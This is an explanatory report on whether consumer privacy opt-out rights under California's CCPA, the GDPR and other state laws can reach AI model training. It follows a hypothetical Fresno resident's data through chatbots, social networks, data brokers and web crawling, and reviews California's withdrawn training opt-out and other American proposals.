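# Whether consumer privacy opt-out rights can extend to AI model training

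## What privacy opt-outs do and how models learn from personal data

A privacy opt-out is a legal right to refuse a use of one's personal data that a company could otherwise make without asking. Under an opt-in rule, the company must get the person's agreement first. Personal data is information, such as a purchase record or a chat message, that relates to an identifiable person. The best-known American opt-out comes from the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) of 2018, which lets residents tell a business to stop selling their data, which the act calls "personal information".

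AI developers, the companies and institutes that train AI models, also use personal data. Letting people opt out of that use is an obvious proposal, but the opt-out for sales does not fit training well. A sale transfers data from one company to another, and a company can stop making such transfers at any time. Training uses data, often inside the company that collected it, to set a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The weights do not change when a person later opts out.

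Ana is an imaginary Fresno resident whose data reaches AI developers by four routes. She talks to a chatbot whose maker trains on conversations. She posts on a social network that trains its own model. A shop sells her purchase history to a data broker (a company that trades in data about people it has no direct dealings with), which resells it to an AI developer. Finally, a developer's software copies pages from the public web, including a local newspaper's page that names her.

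### How the sale opt-out arose and spread

California's opt-out right began with Alastair Mactaggart, who worked in real estate. He spent $3.2 million to put a privacy initiative on the state ballot after an engineer told him how much Google knew about Americans, according to CalMatters' *How did California's new law come about?* Technology companies contributed $1 million to fight the measure, then decided to negotiate. The legislature passed the CCPA a few hours before a deadline, according to IAPP's *California passes landmark privacy legislation* (2018), and Mactaggart agreed to withdraw his initiative. In exchange, the companies won limits on lawsuits. Californians can still sue only over certain data breaches, and the state's Attorney General or its privacy agency handles every other violation.

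Voters amended the law in November 2020 by approving Proposition 24. It expanded the right to opt out of the sale of data to cover "sharing" as well, which means passing data on for advertising that follows a person across websites. It also gave people a separate right to limit the use of sensitive data such as health information. The stated aims of the measure, *The California Privacy Rights Act of 2020* (2020), were broader and included "meaningful control over businesses' use" of personal information. In the findings, sale is just one kind of use, but the opt-out itself is still limited to selling and sharing.

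Other states followed. *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation* (Jones, 2026) cites a technology trade association's count of 23 states with comprehensive privacy laws, four of them enacted in 2026. The law blog Byte Back (2026) counts 24, probably because it includes Florida, whose statute applies only to companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Both counts include laws that are not yet in force. Louisiana's and Oklahoma's take effect on 1 January 2027 and Alabama's on 1 May 2027, according to Wiley's *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again* (2026).

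Most state consumer privacy laws let people opt out of the sale of their data, of targeted advertising and of profiling (automated evaluation of a person's characteristics), according to the privacy scholar Daniel Solove's *U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* (TeachPrivacy, 2026). Iowa's law lets them opt out only of sale. Most of the laws also require consent before a company handles sensitive data, though California relies on an opt-out instead. Most exempt publicly available data, an exemption that matters for the web page that names Ana.

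### What happens after the click

Suppose Ana goes to the shop's website and clicks "Do Not Sell or Share My Personal Information". Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), the shop may not make her open an account or go through a formal identity check. It must stop selling her data as soon as it feasibly can, and within 15 business days at the latest. It must also give her a way to confirm that it has processed the request, and wait at least 12 months before asking her to reconsider.

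An opt-out has much less effect on data a business has already sold. In the regulations' example, a marketing company sends consumers' data to its clients every Friday. It receives a consumer's opt-out request on a Thursday and finishes processing it the following Tuesday, so her data goes out in one more Friday upload. The company must tell the clients who received that upload to honour her request and to pass it on to anyone they gave the data to in the meantime. It does not have to contact clients who received her data only on earlier Fridays. The opt-out also does not require the company to delete its own copy.

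The opt-out also does not apply when a shop gives data to a firm that processes it on the shop's behalf under the required kind of contract, because the regulations do not treat that transfer as a sale.

### Opt-out, objection, withdrawal and deletion

Clicking that link is one of four legal ways to refuse, and public discussion of AI training often runs them together.

Consumers like Ana do not have to give a reason for opting out, and the shop cannot refuse by arguing that its interest in selling her data outweighs her objection. Some exceptions apply, such as when the shop needs to transfer the data to defend a legal claim.

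An objection under European law involves weighing the person's reasons against the company's. The right to object comes from Article 21 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The GDPR lets a company process data without consent on several grounds, including "legitimate interest", meaning an interest of the company's that the person's own interests do not outweigh. Suppose Ana lives in Dublin and the social network relies on this ground to recommend her profile to strangers. She can object because a former colleague is harassing her. The Data Protection Commission's *The right to object to processing of personal data*, written for the Irish public, explains that her grounds must relate to her particular situation. The network must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue.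 If a company uses personal data for direct marketing, it must stop when the person objects, whatever its reasons for continuing.

The right to withdraw consent applies where a company asked for consent to process personal data. If Ana agreed that a fitness app could analyse her heart rate, she may withdraw her consent at any time, and Article 7 of the GDPR requires that withdrawing be as easy as consenting was. Under the same article, withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful, including any analysis the app's maker ran last month.

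Deletion applies to data that a company already holds. If Ana asks the Californian shop to erase three years of orders, it must verify her identity and respond within 45 days, or 90 if it explains the delay. It must also notify every third party to whom it sold or shared the data, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Deletion therefore reaches further down the chain of buyers than the opt-out does.

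The deletion right covers only data that the business collected from the consumer, according to the California Attorney General's *California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)*, a public guide updated in August 2026. It therefore doesn't apply to the broker, which collected nothing from Ana. A separate statute, the Delete Act, does cover brokers. From 1 August 2026, they must check a state database of deletion requests at least every 45 days and erase the data of anyone listed, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *New DROP Requirements Raise the Stakes for Data Brokers* (2026). Afterwards, they generally may not sell new data about that person.

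Under Article 17 of the GDPR, a successful objection can oblige a company to erase the data, and so can a withdrawal of consent if the company has no other legal ground for keeping it. But opting out, objecting and withdrawing consent mainly restrict what a company does with data in the future, and only deletion directly removes data it already holds. Deletion was designed for records such as an order history, which is stored in identifiable rows that a company can find and erase. Training turns records into model parameters, which have no such rows.

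### How a model learns from text

Developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, begin by collecting text. They use automated programs called crawlers to copy pages from the public web, and they add licensed collections and, at some companies, users' conversations. Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, both acknowledge in their summaries that the data may include personal information, the news site PYMNTS reported. Anthropic describes this information as incidental to what it gathers from the internet, and OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce the amount. Neither company names specific datasets, according to Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), so Ana cannot learn from the summaries whether the newspaper's page was included.

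Next the developer strips out the pages' menus and computer code, discards duplicates and junk, and may filter out items such as telephone numbers. Software then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

The first and largest round of training, pretraining, consists of guessing the next token. Take the sentence "Ana opened a bakery in Fresno". Given the words up to "in", the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose it gives "Fresno" a probability *p* of 0.01. The training program scores the error as

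loss = −ln *p*

which here comes to about 4.6. Had the model given "Fresno" a probability of 0.5, the loss would have been about 0.7. The program then works out, for each of the model's many billions of weights, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss)

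In practice, each step averages the slopes over a large batch of passages, and the program repeats this step an enormous number of times. The sentence about Ana changes a vast number of weights by tiny amounts, and later steps adjust those weights further, so no single weight stands for her bakery. A model may still be able to output some passages nearly word for word, especially those that recur many times in the data. Researchers call this memorisation.

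Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on selected examples, turns it into an assistant that answers questions, and conversations like Ana's are well suited to this. The developer then releases the model, either as a service on its own computers or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. Some months later, it replaces the model with a new version, which it may train from scratch or from the old weights.

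A refusal can take effect at several points along this path, and it achieves less as time goes on.

| When Ana refuses | What the developer can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Before collection | Keep her chats out of the training store; skip the page when crawling | Nothing of hers from that source |
| After collection, before training | Remove her text from the dataset, if it can find it | Copies that other companies hold |
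| During pretraining | Drop her text from the batches still to come | The effect of batches already processed |
| Before fine-tuning | Leave her chats out of the examples | Whatever pretraining has already absorbed |
| After release | Delete the stored text; alter the model or block certain answers | Without such changes, the full effect on the weights; copies that others have downloaded |
| Before the next version | Leave her text out of the new dataset | The old version while anyone runs it, and its influence if the new one builds on its weights |

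Opt-outs are harder to honor after a model has been released. Altering a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain data is called unlearning, and it is an entire research field.

Ana's chance of refusing early differs across the four routes. The chatbot's maker knows her account and can attach a refusal to it before using any of her messages. The social network also knows her, but she may have written her posts years before it trained any model, when there was no training to refuse. For her purchase history, she deals with neither the broker nor the developer. The law firm Finnegan notes that Californian brokers must now disclose whether they have sold or shared personal information with AI developers in the past year, but this disclosure comes after the sale. The newspaper page is the hardest case, because Ana did not write it and has no account with anyone involved,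 and the developer may have no way of telling which Ana it concerns.

### Four tests of a meaningful right

Legislators and campaigners often call for "meaningful" control over data. For a right to refuse training, the word can be broken into four tests.

Coverage means whether an opt-out right applies to training at all. In *AI and consumer rights*, the lawyer Ali Jessani concludes that US state privacy laws generally provide no broad right to opt out of AI training, though they do give people certain rights over the personal data used in it.

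An opt-out right is useful only if ordinary people can exercise it without unreasonable effort. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, says in The Markup's *Why a new California law could change the way all Americans browse* (2025) that having to click a link on every individual website is "not really a meaningful privacy right". For sales of personal data, California already requires businesses to honour a signal, such as the Global Privacy Control, that a browser automatically sends to every site a person visits. By the beginning of 2027, companies that make browsers must offer such a signal. That law does not require developers to treat it as a refusal of AI training.

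Effect concerns whether honouring a person's refusal changes the model. This question hardly arises for a sale, because a company that stops selling her data has done what she asked. For training, the answer depends on which row of the table applies to her.

Proof here means that someone outside the company can check whether it honored an opt-out. Sale opt-outs are imperfect on this measure, because the confirmation Ana receives comes from the company itself. Law360's *Wyden Presses States To Tackle Data Privacy Law Evasion* reports that Senator Ron Wyden has asked state regulators to go after companies that selectively ignore opt-out requests. An investigator can still look for sold data at the buyer, but there is no second party to ask when a company trains a model on data it collected itself.

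A right can do well on some of these tests and badly on others. Suppose the chatbot has a setting that stops the company from training on Ana's conversations, and she finds it and switches it on within a minute. For this one route, the right covers training and she can use it. But if the company released a model a week earlier that was fine-tuned on last year's chats, her opt-out doesn't change that model. She also can't check whether this year's chats are kept out of the next one.

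## Which training a sale opt-out already covers

California's sale opt-out does not mention AI training, so whether it applies depends on how the statute defines a sale. The definitions are in section 1798.140 of the state's Civil Code. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 435* (2025), which sought to amend them, reprints them in full.

A business sells personal data when it passes the data to a third party "for monetary or other valuable consideration". Passing on includes renting the data out or making it available, and the consideration can be anything of value, such as a discount on software. The opt-out also covers "sharing" data for cross-site advertising, but training a language model is not advertising, so the cases below depend on whether the business sells the data.

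A third party is anyone except the business a person is deliberately dealing with and that business's service providers and contractors. A service provider processes data on a business's behalf under a written contract. The contract must forbid the provider to sell the data or use it for purposes outside the contract, and restrict mixing it with data from other sources. Contractors work under nearly identical terms.

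These duties apply only to a "business", meaning a for-profit company that either has annual revenue above $25 million (a figure the state adjusts), buys, sells or shares the data of at least 100,000 people or households a year, or earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing data. The act therefore excludes government bodies and many non-profit institutes that train models.

| What happens to Ana's data | Is it a sale? | What decides it |
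|---|---|---|
| A broker sells her purchase history to a developer | Yes | The developer is a "third party" and pays |
| A social network trains its own model on her posts | No | No "third party" receives the posts |
| A shop's software vendor trains its general model on her messages to the shop | Usually not | The vendor is a "service provider" if it keeps within its limits |
| A developer copies a newspaper's web page that names her | No | The page is "publicly available" |
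| A company licenses out a model that can output her data | Arguable | Whether this is "making available" her personal data |

### A broker's sale to a developer

The opt-out works best for the purchase history. The developer is a third party because it is buying for itself and Ana has no dealings with it. Its plan to train on the data doesn't change that. If she opts out with the broker, the broker has the usual 15 business days to stop selling her data. If she opts out at the shop, the shop must stop selling her data to the broker. Section 1798.115 of the *California Consumer Privacy Act* also bars a buyer such as the broker from reselling her data unless she has received explicit notice and a chance to opt out. If Ana were under 16 and the shop knew it, the shop would need permission before selling her data at all.

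The duty to notify buyers is harder to apply to training. Suppose Ana opts out with a broker on Monday, and the broker sends a developer another file containing her data on Wednesday before it finishes processing her request on Friday. The broker must tell the developer about her request and direct it to comply. But Ana asked that nobody sell or share her data, and the developer can train on Wednesday's file without doing either.

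The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations point to a stricter reading. In one example, a seller demands documents showing that the buyer "no longer retains or uses" the data of people whose opt-outs the seller forwarded. On that reading, the developer should remove Ana's records from its training data. The regulations do not address models already trained on those records. The duty to notify also does not cover files sent before Monday.

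The regulations also require every seller to have a contract with the buyer that names the specific purposes for which the buyer may use the data. Without one, the buyer may not use the data at all. If the broker's contract allows only fraud prevention, the developer may not train a chatbot on the file. This limit applies whether or not the consumer opts out, but the broker and the developer choose the purposes, so they can write "training AI models" into the contract.

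### Why a company's own training escapes

When the social network trains its own model on Ana's posts, it doesn't sell them, because it passes nothing to a third party. The same is true when the chatbot's maker trains on her conversations. If Ana clicks "Do Not Sell or Share My Personal Information" on the network's site, the network can fully honour her request and still train on all her posts.

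Corporate structure can affect whether a transfer counts as a sale. The act treats a parent company and its subsidiary as one business if they share a brand that an average consumer would recognise. If the network owns an AI laboratory with an unrelated name, the laboratory may be a third party, and giving it Ana's posts in return for something of value could be a sale. The act does not count the transfer of data to a company that acquires the whole network as a sale. A developer could therefore obtain Ana's posts by buying the network, even if she had opted out of their sale, but it would have to give notice if it used the data in ways that materially depart from earlier promises.

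The agency's regulations that took effect in 2026 define "train" for rules on risk assessments, which apply to companies training technology that replaces human decision-making. The regulations also let people opt out of such technology, but that right concerns decisions about the person, such as whether she gets a loan. It does not stop a company from using her data to train the technology.

### Vendors that learn from their clients' data

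Suppose the shop uses a vendor's software to answer customers' messages. The vendor trains its general model on those messages, including Ana's, and offers that model to hundreds of other shops. Her opt-out does not stop the shop from sending her messages to a service provider, so the question is whether the vendor may use them for training.

The regulations let a service provider use a client's data internally to build or improve the services it provides to that client, even if the contract does not mention this. It may not use the personal data to perform services for anyone else. In the agency's example, an email marketing firm may study how a client's customers respond to messages and offer the improved service to everyone, but it may not use that client's mailing list to send emails for another client.

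A general model can fall on either side of this line. If it learns from Ana's messages how customers tend to describe a late parcel, it resembles the improved email service. If staff at another shop can get it to output her home address, it is much closer to the reused mailing list. The vendor may not know which kind of model it has until it tests for memorised text. The restriction on mixing data from different sources is also a problem, since a general model usually trains on many clients' data at once. The restriction does not apply where the regulations expressly permit mixing, but the permission to improve services does not make clear whether it covers mixing.

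A vendor whose contract lacks the required limits is not a service provider, and under the regulations, giving it data may count as a sale. If it does, Ana could opt out. But she would have trouble finding out whether the limits are missing, because the contract is between the shop and the vendor. If she writes to the vendor, it may reply that it cannot act on her request because it is only a service provider.

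### Public pages

When a developer's crawler copies the newspaper's page about Ana, the newspaper gets nothing in return, so there is no sale. If the newspaper licensed its archive to the developer for a fee, Ana still could not opt out, because the act's definition of personal information excludes anything "publicly available".

The term covers government records that are lawfully open to the public and information that a business reasonably believes was lawfully made public by the person or by widely distributed media. It also covers information passed on by someone the person told, if she did not restrict it to a specific audience. The definition separately excludes truthful, lawfully obtained information on matters of public concern.

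This exemption defeats the opt-out and every other right in the act, because those rights apply only to personal information. Ana therefore cannot have the page deleted from the developer's dataset either. This is true even if the page mentions her illness, because the act does not treat public information as sensitive.

The exemption also weakens her position against the social network. Posts she published to everyone would fall outside the opt-out, even if the network sold them to another developer, because she made them public herself. Her friends-only posts and the network's records of what she clicked on remain personal data.

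A business that extracts a faceprint from Ana's public photographs without her knowledge cannot call the faceprint publicly available. Stolen data does not become publicly available just because a thief posted it online, although a developer that copied it among billions of other pages might argue that it reasonably believed the page was lawful. The law firm Coblentz notes that a company selling only public information may not count as a data broker, but that using public records does not exempt a company entirely.

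Senate Bill 435 would have removed the exempt category for information passed on by other people, but would have left the newspaper page exempt. A committee held the bill on 13 August 2026, so all three categories remain in force.

### Releasing a model that can output personal data

Selling a spreadsheet that contains Ana's address is plainly a sale of her data, but it is less clear whether licensing a model that can output her address is one too. A 2024 amendment added AI systems "capable of outputting personal information" to the act's list of formats in which personal data can exist. If the model contains her address in this sense, a developer that licenses it to other companies for a fee appears to be making her data available to third parties for money.

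This argument also has limits. A developer that publishes its weights for free receives no payment, although it may gain something else of value. If the model only repeats what the newspaper printed, the exemption for public information applies.

Under this argument, a developer that bought Ana's purchase history and licensed out a model that could output it might itself be a data broker, with a duty to register and process deletion requests. The statutory definition covers only businesses that "knowingly" collect and sell personal data, so the developer could reply that it did not knowingly sell anything about her.

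### The rule on reasonable expectations

The act also restricts what a company does with data it keeps. Under section 1798.100, a company's use of personal data must be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purpose for which it collected the data, or to another disclosed purpose that is compatible with the context in which it collected the data. Under section 7002 of the regulations, whether either purpose qualifies depends on what consumers reasonably expect, based on factors such as their relationship with the company, the kind of data, how the company obtained it, and how clearly the company explained its purpose.

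One example in the regulations comes close to AI training. A company collects files to provide cloud storage, then uses them to develop an unrelated facial recognition service. The agency describes the link between those purposes as weak, whereas the link is strong when a company uses data to repair errors in the service the person asked for.

Ana's chats probably fall between these examples. If the sign-up screen tells her plainly that the company trains on conversations to improve the chatbot, she can reasonably expect that use. The social network has a harder case because Ana posted holiday photographs for her friends, perhaps ten years before the network built a general-purpose model for business customers. The regulations judge compatibility by what she expected when the network collected the data, so announcing the new purpose later would not be enough. The network could argue that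 the training is "internal research for technological development", which the act lists as a business purpose. Whether a new use is on that list is one factor in judging compatibility.

If a use fails this test, the company must first get the person's consent, which the person may withdraw at any time. Accepting broad terms of use does not count as consent. For training that fails the test, Californians therefore already have an opt-in, which is stronger than an opt-out.

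The rule covers some training, but it depends on regulators to enforce it. It places a duty on companies, and Ana has no link to click or form to send that invokes it. She cannot sue over a violation and can only complain to the agency, which may not investigate.

### Limiting the use of sensitive data

Under the right to limit, Ana can tell a business to use her sensitive data only for certain permitted purposes, and the business has 15 business days to comply. Sensitive data includes her precise location, her health data, and the contents of her emails and text messages unless the business was the intended recipient.

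Suppose Ana tells the chatbot that she has diabetes. Two large exceptions to the right could allow the developer to train on that conversation. First, a business may still use sensitive data to "improve, upgrade, or enhance" a service it owns. In the agency's example, a car rental company uses customers' driving licences to test its text recognition software. Second, the right does not apply to data that a company handles without the purpose of inferring characteristics about the person. A developer can argue that it wants its model to learn how people write about diabetes and has no interest in Ana's own health.

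The improvement exception may not cover every kind of training. The act lists improving a service separately from internal research for technological development, and it permits only the first after a person has used the right to limit. Adjusting the chatbot on the person's messages looks like an improvement. Using them to build a new model for a different product looks more like research, so the refusal is more likely to hold. One round of training may serve both purposes.

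### Deletion and its exceptions

Ana can also ask the chatbot's maker and the social network to delete what she has given them. If they delete her chats and posts before the next training run, the new model cannot learn from those copies. Unlike the opt-out, deletion can keep her data out of a company's own training.

A company can refuse a request if it reasonably needs the data for one of several purposes. Some are narrow, such as honouring a warranty or meeting a legal obligation. The broadest covers "solely internal uses" that fit the consumer's expectations and the context in which she provided the data. A developer could argue that training is an internal use, although the argument is weaker if it sells the resulting model. A company that refuses part of a request must explain why and may use the data it keeps only for the excepted purpose.

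The regulations also let a company comply by deidentifying the data instead of erasing it. This means altering the data so that nobody can reasonably link it to Ana, and promising publicly not to reverse the change. The data is then no longer personal information, so the company can train on it. Deidentifying a list of purchases may be easy, but Ana's chats are much harder because she may mention her bakery, her street and her sister's name in ordinary sentences. The company may also postpone deleting backup copies until it next restores them or uses them commercially.

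To keep her past posts out of the network's model, Ana has to delete them from the network. An opt-out from training would let her leave them up.

### What data brokers must now disclose and delete

Ana has stronger rights against data brokers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 361* (2025), which the governor signed on 8 October 2025, requires each broker to answer a question about sales to AI developers when it registers with the state each year. A California Assembly committee proposed this question as an amendment, along with questions about sales to governments and foreign actors. The bill's definition of a developer includes companies that substantially modify someone else's generative AI system.

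The broker only has to answer yes or no. It does not have to name the developer, say how many people's records it sold, or say whether the developer wanted the data for training or another purpose, such as marketing. The answers are public, so Ana can see which brokers supply AI developers, but not whether her own records were in a sale.

The first answers, covering 2025, came in 2026. In March, California published a list of more than 500 brokers (Bloomberg Government, *California Reveals Brokers Selling Data to AI Firms and Overseas*, 2026). By August, more than 30 of them, or roughly one in twenty, had disclosed sales to generative AI developers (Stanford University, 2026). The true share may be higher. Daniel Ho, who directs Stanford's RegLab, told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the disclosures are "far from complete".

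The state has found errors too. *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026), from the California Privacy Protection Agency (now called CalPrivacy), warns brokers about incorrect registrations. The fine is $200 for each day that wrong information appears in the registry, even if the mistake was accidental.

Ana can stop data brokers from selling her information to developers without knowing which brokers do so. California's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) lets her send one request to every registered broker. She proves that she lives in the state and enters identifiers such as her email address and telephone number. The platform scrambles these into codes, and brokers scramble their own records the same way to look for matches. A broker that cannot verify her request must still treat it as an opt-out from sale.

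By the beginning of October, two months after brokers had to start processing these requests, more than 550,000 people had signed up and the platform covered over 650 brokers, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026). At least one broker had deleted data for 99% of users, and at least 100 brokers had done so for 70%. Before the platform, people had to contact brokers one at a time, and few did. Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* found that 145 brokers had reported no deletion requests and another 130 fewer than 100. Even so, 550,000 people is under 2% of the state's population.

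Brokers have also made it hard to use these rights. *Privacy Without Remedy*, a study of broker compliance by Gueorguieva, King and colleagues (2026), came out in June, before brokers had to process DROP requests. A Stanford policy brief, *Regulating Data Brokers in the Age of AI*, reports that many brokers obstructed people's requests and ignored disclosure rules. DROP removes some of those obstacles by sparing people each broker's forms.

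For AI training, the platform mainly protects Ana against future sales. A broker must tell its service providers and contractors to delete her data, but the statute does not require it to tell past buyers. A developer that bought her purchase history in July can keep the file after the broker deletes its copy. Public information is exempt here too.

Failing to delete data can cost a broker $200 per request per day, so the total can quickly become large across hundreds of thousands of requests. From 2028, an independent auditor must check each broker's compliance every three years. The audit does not cover the developers that bought the data.

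## American proposals for a right to refuse training

California's right to opt out of data sales doesn't cover most AI training because it applies only when a business transfers data to another party. Between 2023 and 2025, the California Privacy Protection Agency drafted a right that would have covered training itself, put it out for public comment and then removed it. Legislators and regulators elsewhere have tried other approaches, including disclosure duties, opt-in rules and a right to sue.

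### How California's draft would have worked

The 2020 amendments to the CCPA required the agency to write rules on opting out of a business's "use of automated decisionmaking technology" (ADMT). The agency's first draft, in late 2023, included a right to refuse the use of one's data to train ADMT, but only as an option for its board to discuss. Data Protection Report's *California proposes rules for automated decision making* (2023) found it unclear what the right would require in practice, for example for models that had already been trained.

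The formal proposal came on 22 November 2024. Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), people could refuse the use of their data to train ADMT that was "capable of being used" for any of four purposes: making a significant decision about someone (such as whether to hire or lend to them), establishing a person's identity, identifying or profiling people by physical or biological characteristics, and generating deepfakes.

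A recruitment firm would have had to let Ana refuse the use of her job application to train a screening tool, and the social network would have had to let her refuse the use of her friends-only photographs to train face recognition. It is less clear whether she could have refused training on her chats. Elsewhere in the proposal, the agency listed generative models "such as large language models" as a separate reason for a company to assess privacy risks, but it left them off the opt-out list, so it probably did not mean the opt-out to cover every chatbot. Still, a general-purpose model can sort job applications, so its developer might have had to offer the opt-out anyway.

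The opt-out procedure resembled the one for data sales, but some terms were stricter. Before training, a company had to tell people which of the four purposes the technology could serve and which categories of their data it planned to use. It could not describe its purpose as "to improve our services". A company that dealt with people online had to put a link to an opt-out form in this notice, and a cookie banner was not enough.

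The agency allowed no exceptions for training. An employer that used ADMT to assign shifts could avoid offering an opt-out if it had tested the tool for accuracy and discrimination, but a company that trained ADMT had to offer one "in all circumstances".

If Ana refused before training began, the company could not start using her data. If she refused later, it had 15 business days to stop and to pass her refusal on to anyone it had given the data to for that processing. It also had to "neither use nor retain" the data it had already processed, a rule the sale opt-out lacks. But this duty applied to the data, and the draft did not mention the model weights that the data had helped to set. A company could have deleted Ana's application and argued that running the trained model did not count as using the application.

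The act would have left two of Ana's four routes largely unaffected. The newspaper page is publicly available, so the act would not have covered it. The developer that bought her purchase history would have had to notify her through the channel it mainly uses to deal with her, but it has no dealings with her.

A consumer would also have struggled to check whether a company had honoured her refusal. The draft created a right to ask how a company used ADMT, but exempted companies that used it only for training. The act's general right to know still applied, but it has worked poorly for training data. Melodi Dincer of UCLA and researchers at two other universities told the agency in August 2024 that they had used this right to ask seven AI companies what data about them had gone into training, and that none had given a usable answer. Meta asked for screenshots showing its models revealing the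 researcher's personal data, and Microsoft sent unexplained spreadsheets that appeared to include search histories.

### The dispute over the agency's power

In its *Initial Statement of Reasons*, the California Privacy Protection Agency justified the right as a way to protect people's control of their data, and argued that other regulators had already limited training that undermined that control. It cited US Federal Trade Commission actions over children's voice recordings at Amazon and face recognition in a photo storage app, Italy's dispute with OpenAI over ChatGPT, and a Canadian investigation of the face recognition company Clearview AI. These were cases against particular companies under other laws, so they offer stronger support for the policy than for the agency's power to adopt it in California.

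The California Chamber of Commerce challenged that power in *CCPA Rulemaking* (2025), a comment it filed that February. The statute authorises rules about a business's "use" of ADMT, and the Chamber argued that training is not a use because it "does not involve making a decision about any particular consumer" and only creates or improves the technology. The Chamber also argued that the statute creates no separate ADMT opt-out, and that the agency could therefore only explain how the existing opt-outs, such as the one for sales, apply when a company uses ADMT.

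The Chamber also argued that the phrase "capable of being used" would burden companies because of theoretical uses of their technology. It warned that opt-outs would make training data less representative and the resulting systems less accurate and less fair.

The argument about "use" is strong. The draft referred to "training uses" of ADMT, but a firm that trains a screening tool on Ana's application is using her data to build the technology. It uses the technology only when it screens somebody. The claim that no separate opt-out exists is weaker, because the statute requires the agency to write rules on "opt-out rights" for ADMT, and the agency has since adopted an opt-out for significant decisions. The warning about representative data depends on who opts out. If a small share of people opt out more or less at random, the data changes little, but if older people opt out far more often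 than younger ones, a model may serve older people worse.

The Chamber could also quote Alastair Mactaggart, who had started the campaign behind the CCPA and sat on the agency's board. At a meeting in November 2024, he called automated decision-making "just a tool" that "does not inherently impact privacy". He also warned that the proposed risk assessments would apply to almost any business using software and overwhelm the agency.

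In February 2025, Consumer Reports, a consumer advocacy organisation, replied to doubts about the rules as a whole. It wrote that the agency had "clear statutory authority" and cited the clauses that direct it to write rules on risk assessments and ADMT opt-outs. Those clauses undercut the Chamber's claim that there is no ADMT opt-out, but they do not settle whether training counts as a use. Dincer and her co-signatories had already argued more broadly that, because the act is meant to give people control over their data, people should decide whether companies may train generative AI on it. The agency withdrew the right before any court had to choose between these readings.

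### Why the agency removed the right

The agency published a revised text without the training opt-out on 9 May 2025. By then it was under political pressure. According to the National Law Review, Governor Gavin Newsom was among those who urged it not to stifle AI innovation. The board adopted the rules on 24 July, and they took effect on 1 January 2026.

According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025), the agency narrowed the ADMT rules at commenters' request, to make them more like other jurisdictions' laws, and to simplify compliance "at this time". It deleted the training clause to match its new definition of ADMT, which covers only technology that makes decisions without human involvement.

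That explanation is incomplete, because the agency could have kept an opt-out from training for this narrower class of technology, just as it kept a duty to assess the risks of such training. It did not cite a lack of legal power as a reason for deleting the opt-out, and it reserved the option to revisit the scope of the ADMT rules later.

Morgan Lewis' *CPPA Board Finalizes New Rules on ADMT, Cybersecurity Audits, and Risk Assessments* (2025) instead attributes the removal of the AI provisions to the agency wanting the legislature to act first. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons Appendix B* is consistent with this, as the agency tells commenters that it looks forward to working with the legislature and the governor on future policy. In IAPP's *CPPA Board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules*, Mactaggart says that "nothing is written in stone"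 and that the board can always re-evaluate the rules.

Consumer groups saw the revision as a retreat. In June 2025, Consumer Reports objected that fewer Californians would learn how companies use their data in important decisions, and that the agency had removed provisions that made it easier for people to exercise their rights.

### What survives in the final rules

Companies have until 1 January 2027 to offer the surviving ADMT opt-out, which covers significant decisions but not training.

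The remaining rule on training requires a company to weigh the risks to people's privacy against the benefits before it trains certain kinds of technology on personal data. The 2024 draft applied this rule to generative models and to any technology that could be used for one of the four purposes on the opt-out list. The final version drops deepfakes and generative models, and it applies only if the company intends to use the technology for one of the remaining purposes, such as facial recognition.

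The training rule therefore doesn't require an assessment from a developer that trains a general chatbot on Ana's messages. The developer may still need one because some of her messages describe her diabetes, and processing sensitive data also requires an assessment. Selling data does too, so the broker must assess its sale of her purchase history.

The agency also weakened the assessments. The draft would have barred a company from going ahead if the risks to privacy outweighed the benefits, but the final rules describe preventing this only as the goal of an assessment. Companies no longer have to send the agency a summary of each assessment. They report how many they carried out, attest that they did so, and must hand over a full report within 30 days if the agency or the Attorney General asks. Ana does not receive a copy, and she cannot use an assessment to keep her data out of training.

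### Other American models

Other proposals differ in what they require, whose data they cover and who can enforce them.

| Model | What it requires | Data it covers | Who enforces it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's 2024 draft | An opt-out from training four kinds of ADMT | Personal data | The privacy agency and the Attorney General | The agency removed it in May 2025 |
| Connecticut's privacy law | A statement on whether the company trains large language models on personal data | Personal data | The Attorney General | In force since July 2026 |
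| New Jersey's draft rule | Consent, if training is to count as exempt research | Personal data | The Attorney General | Proposed in June 2025 |
| Illinois SB 3180 | Training off by default, or consent to indefinite retention | Data from people's use of an AI service | Users and the Attorney General | A bill; duties would start in January 2027 |
| AI CONSENT Act | Opt-in | Personal data held by online platforms | The Federal Trade Commission | Lapsed in January 2025 |
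| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Opt-in | Personal data and copyrighted works | Individuals, in court | Introduced in July 2025 |

Connecticut imposes the lightest duty. Since July 2026, companies must state in their privacy notices whether they collect, use or sell personal data to train large language models. The duty gives people no way to refuse. If Ana lived in Hartford and read that the social network trains on posts, she would have to use another right, such as deletion. The duty also covers only large language models, so a company could train an image generator on her photographs without mentioning it in this statement.

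New Jersey's privacy law exempts data that a company uses for internal research to develop its products. A draft rule would stop companies from relying on that exemption for AI training unless the people whose data they use had agreed. The rule targets the kind of argument a Californian developer could make by calling its training "internal research for technological development". Without the exemption, a company could still train on the data, but the law's ordinary duties would apply.

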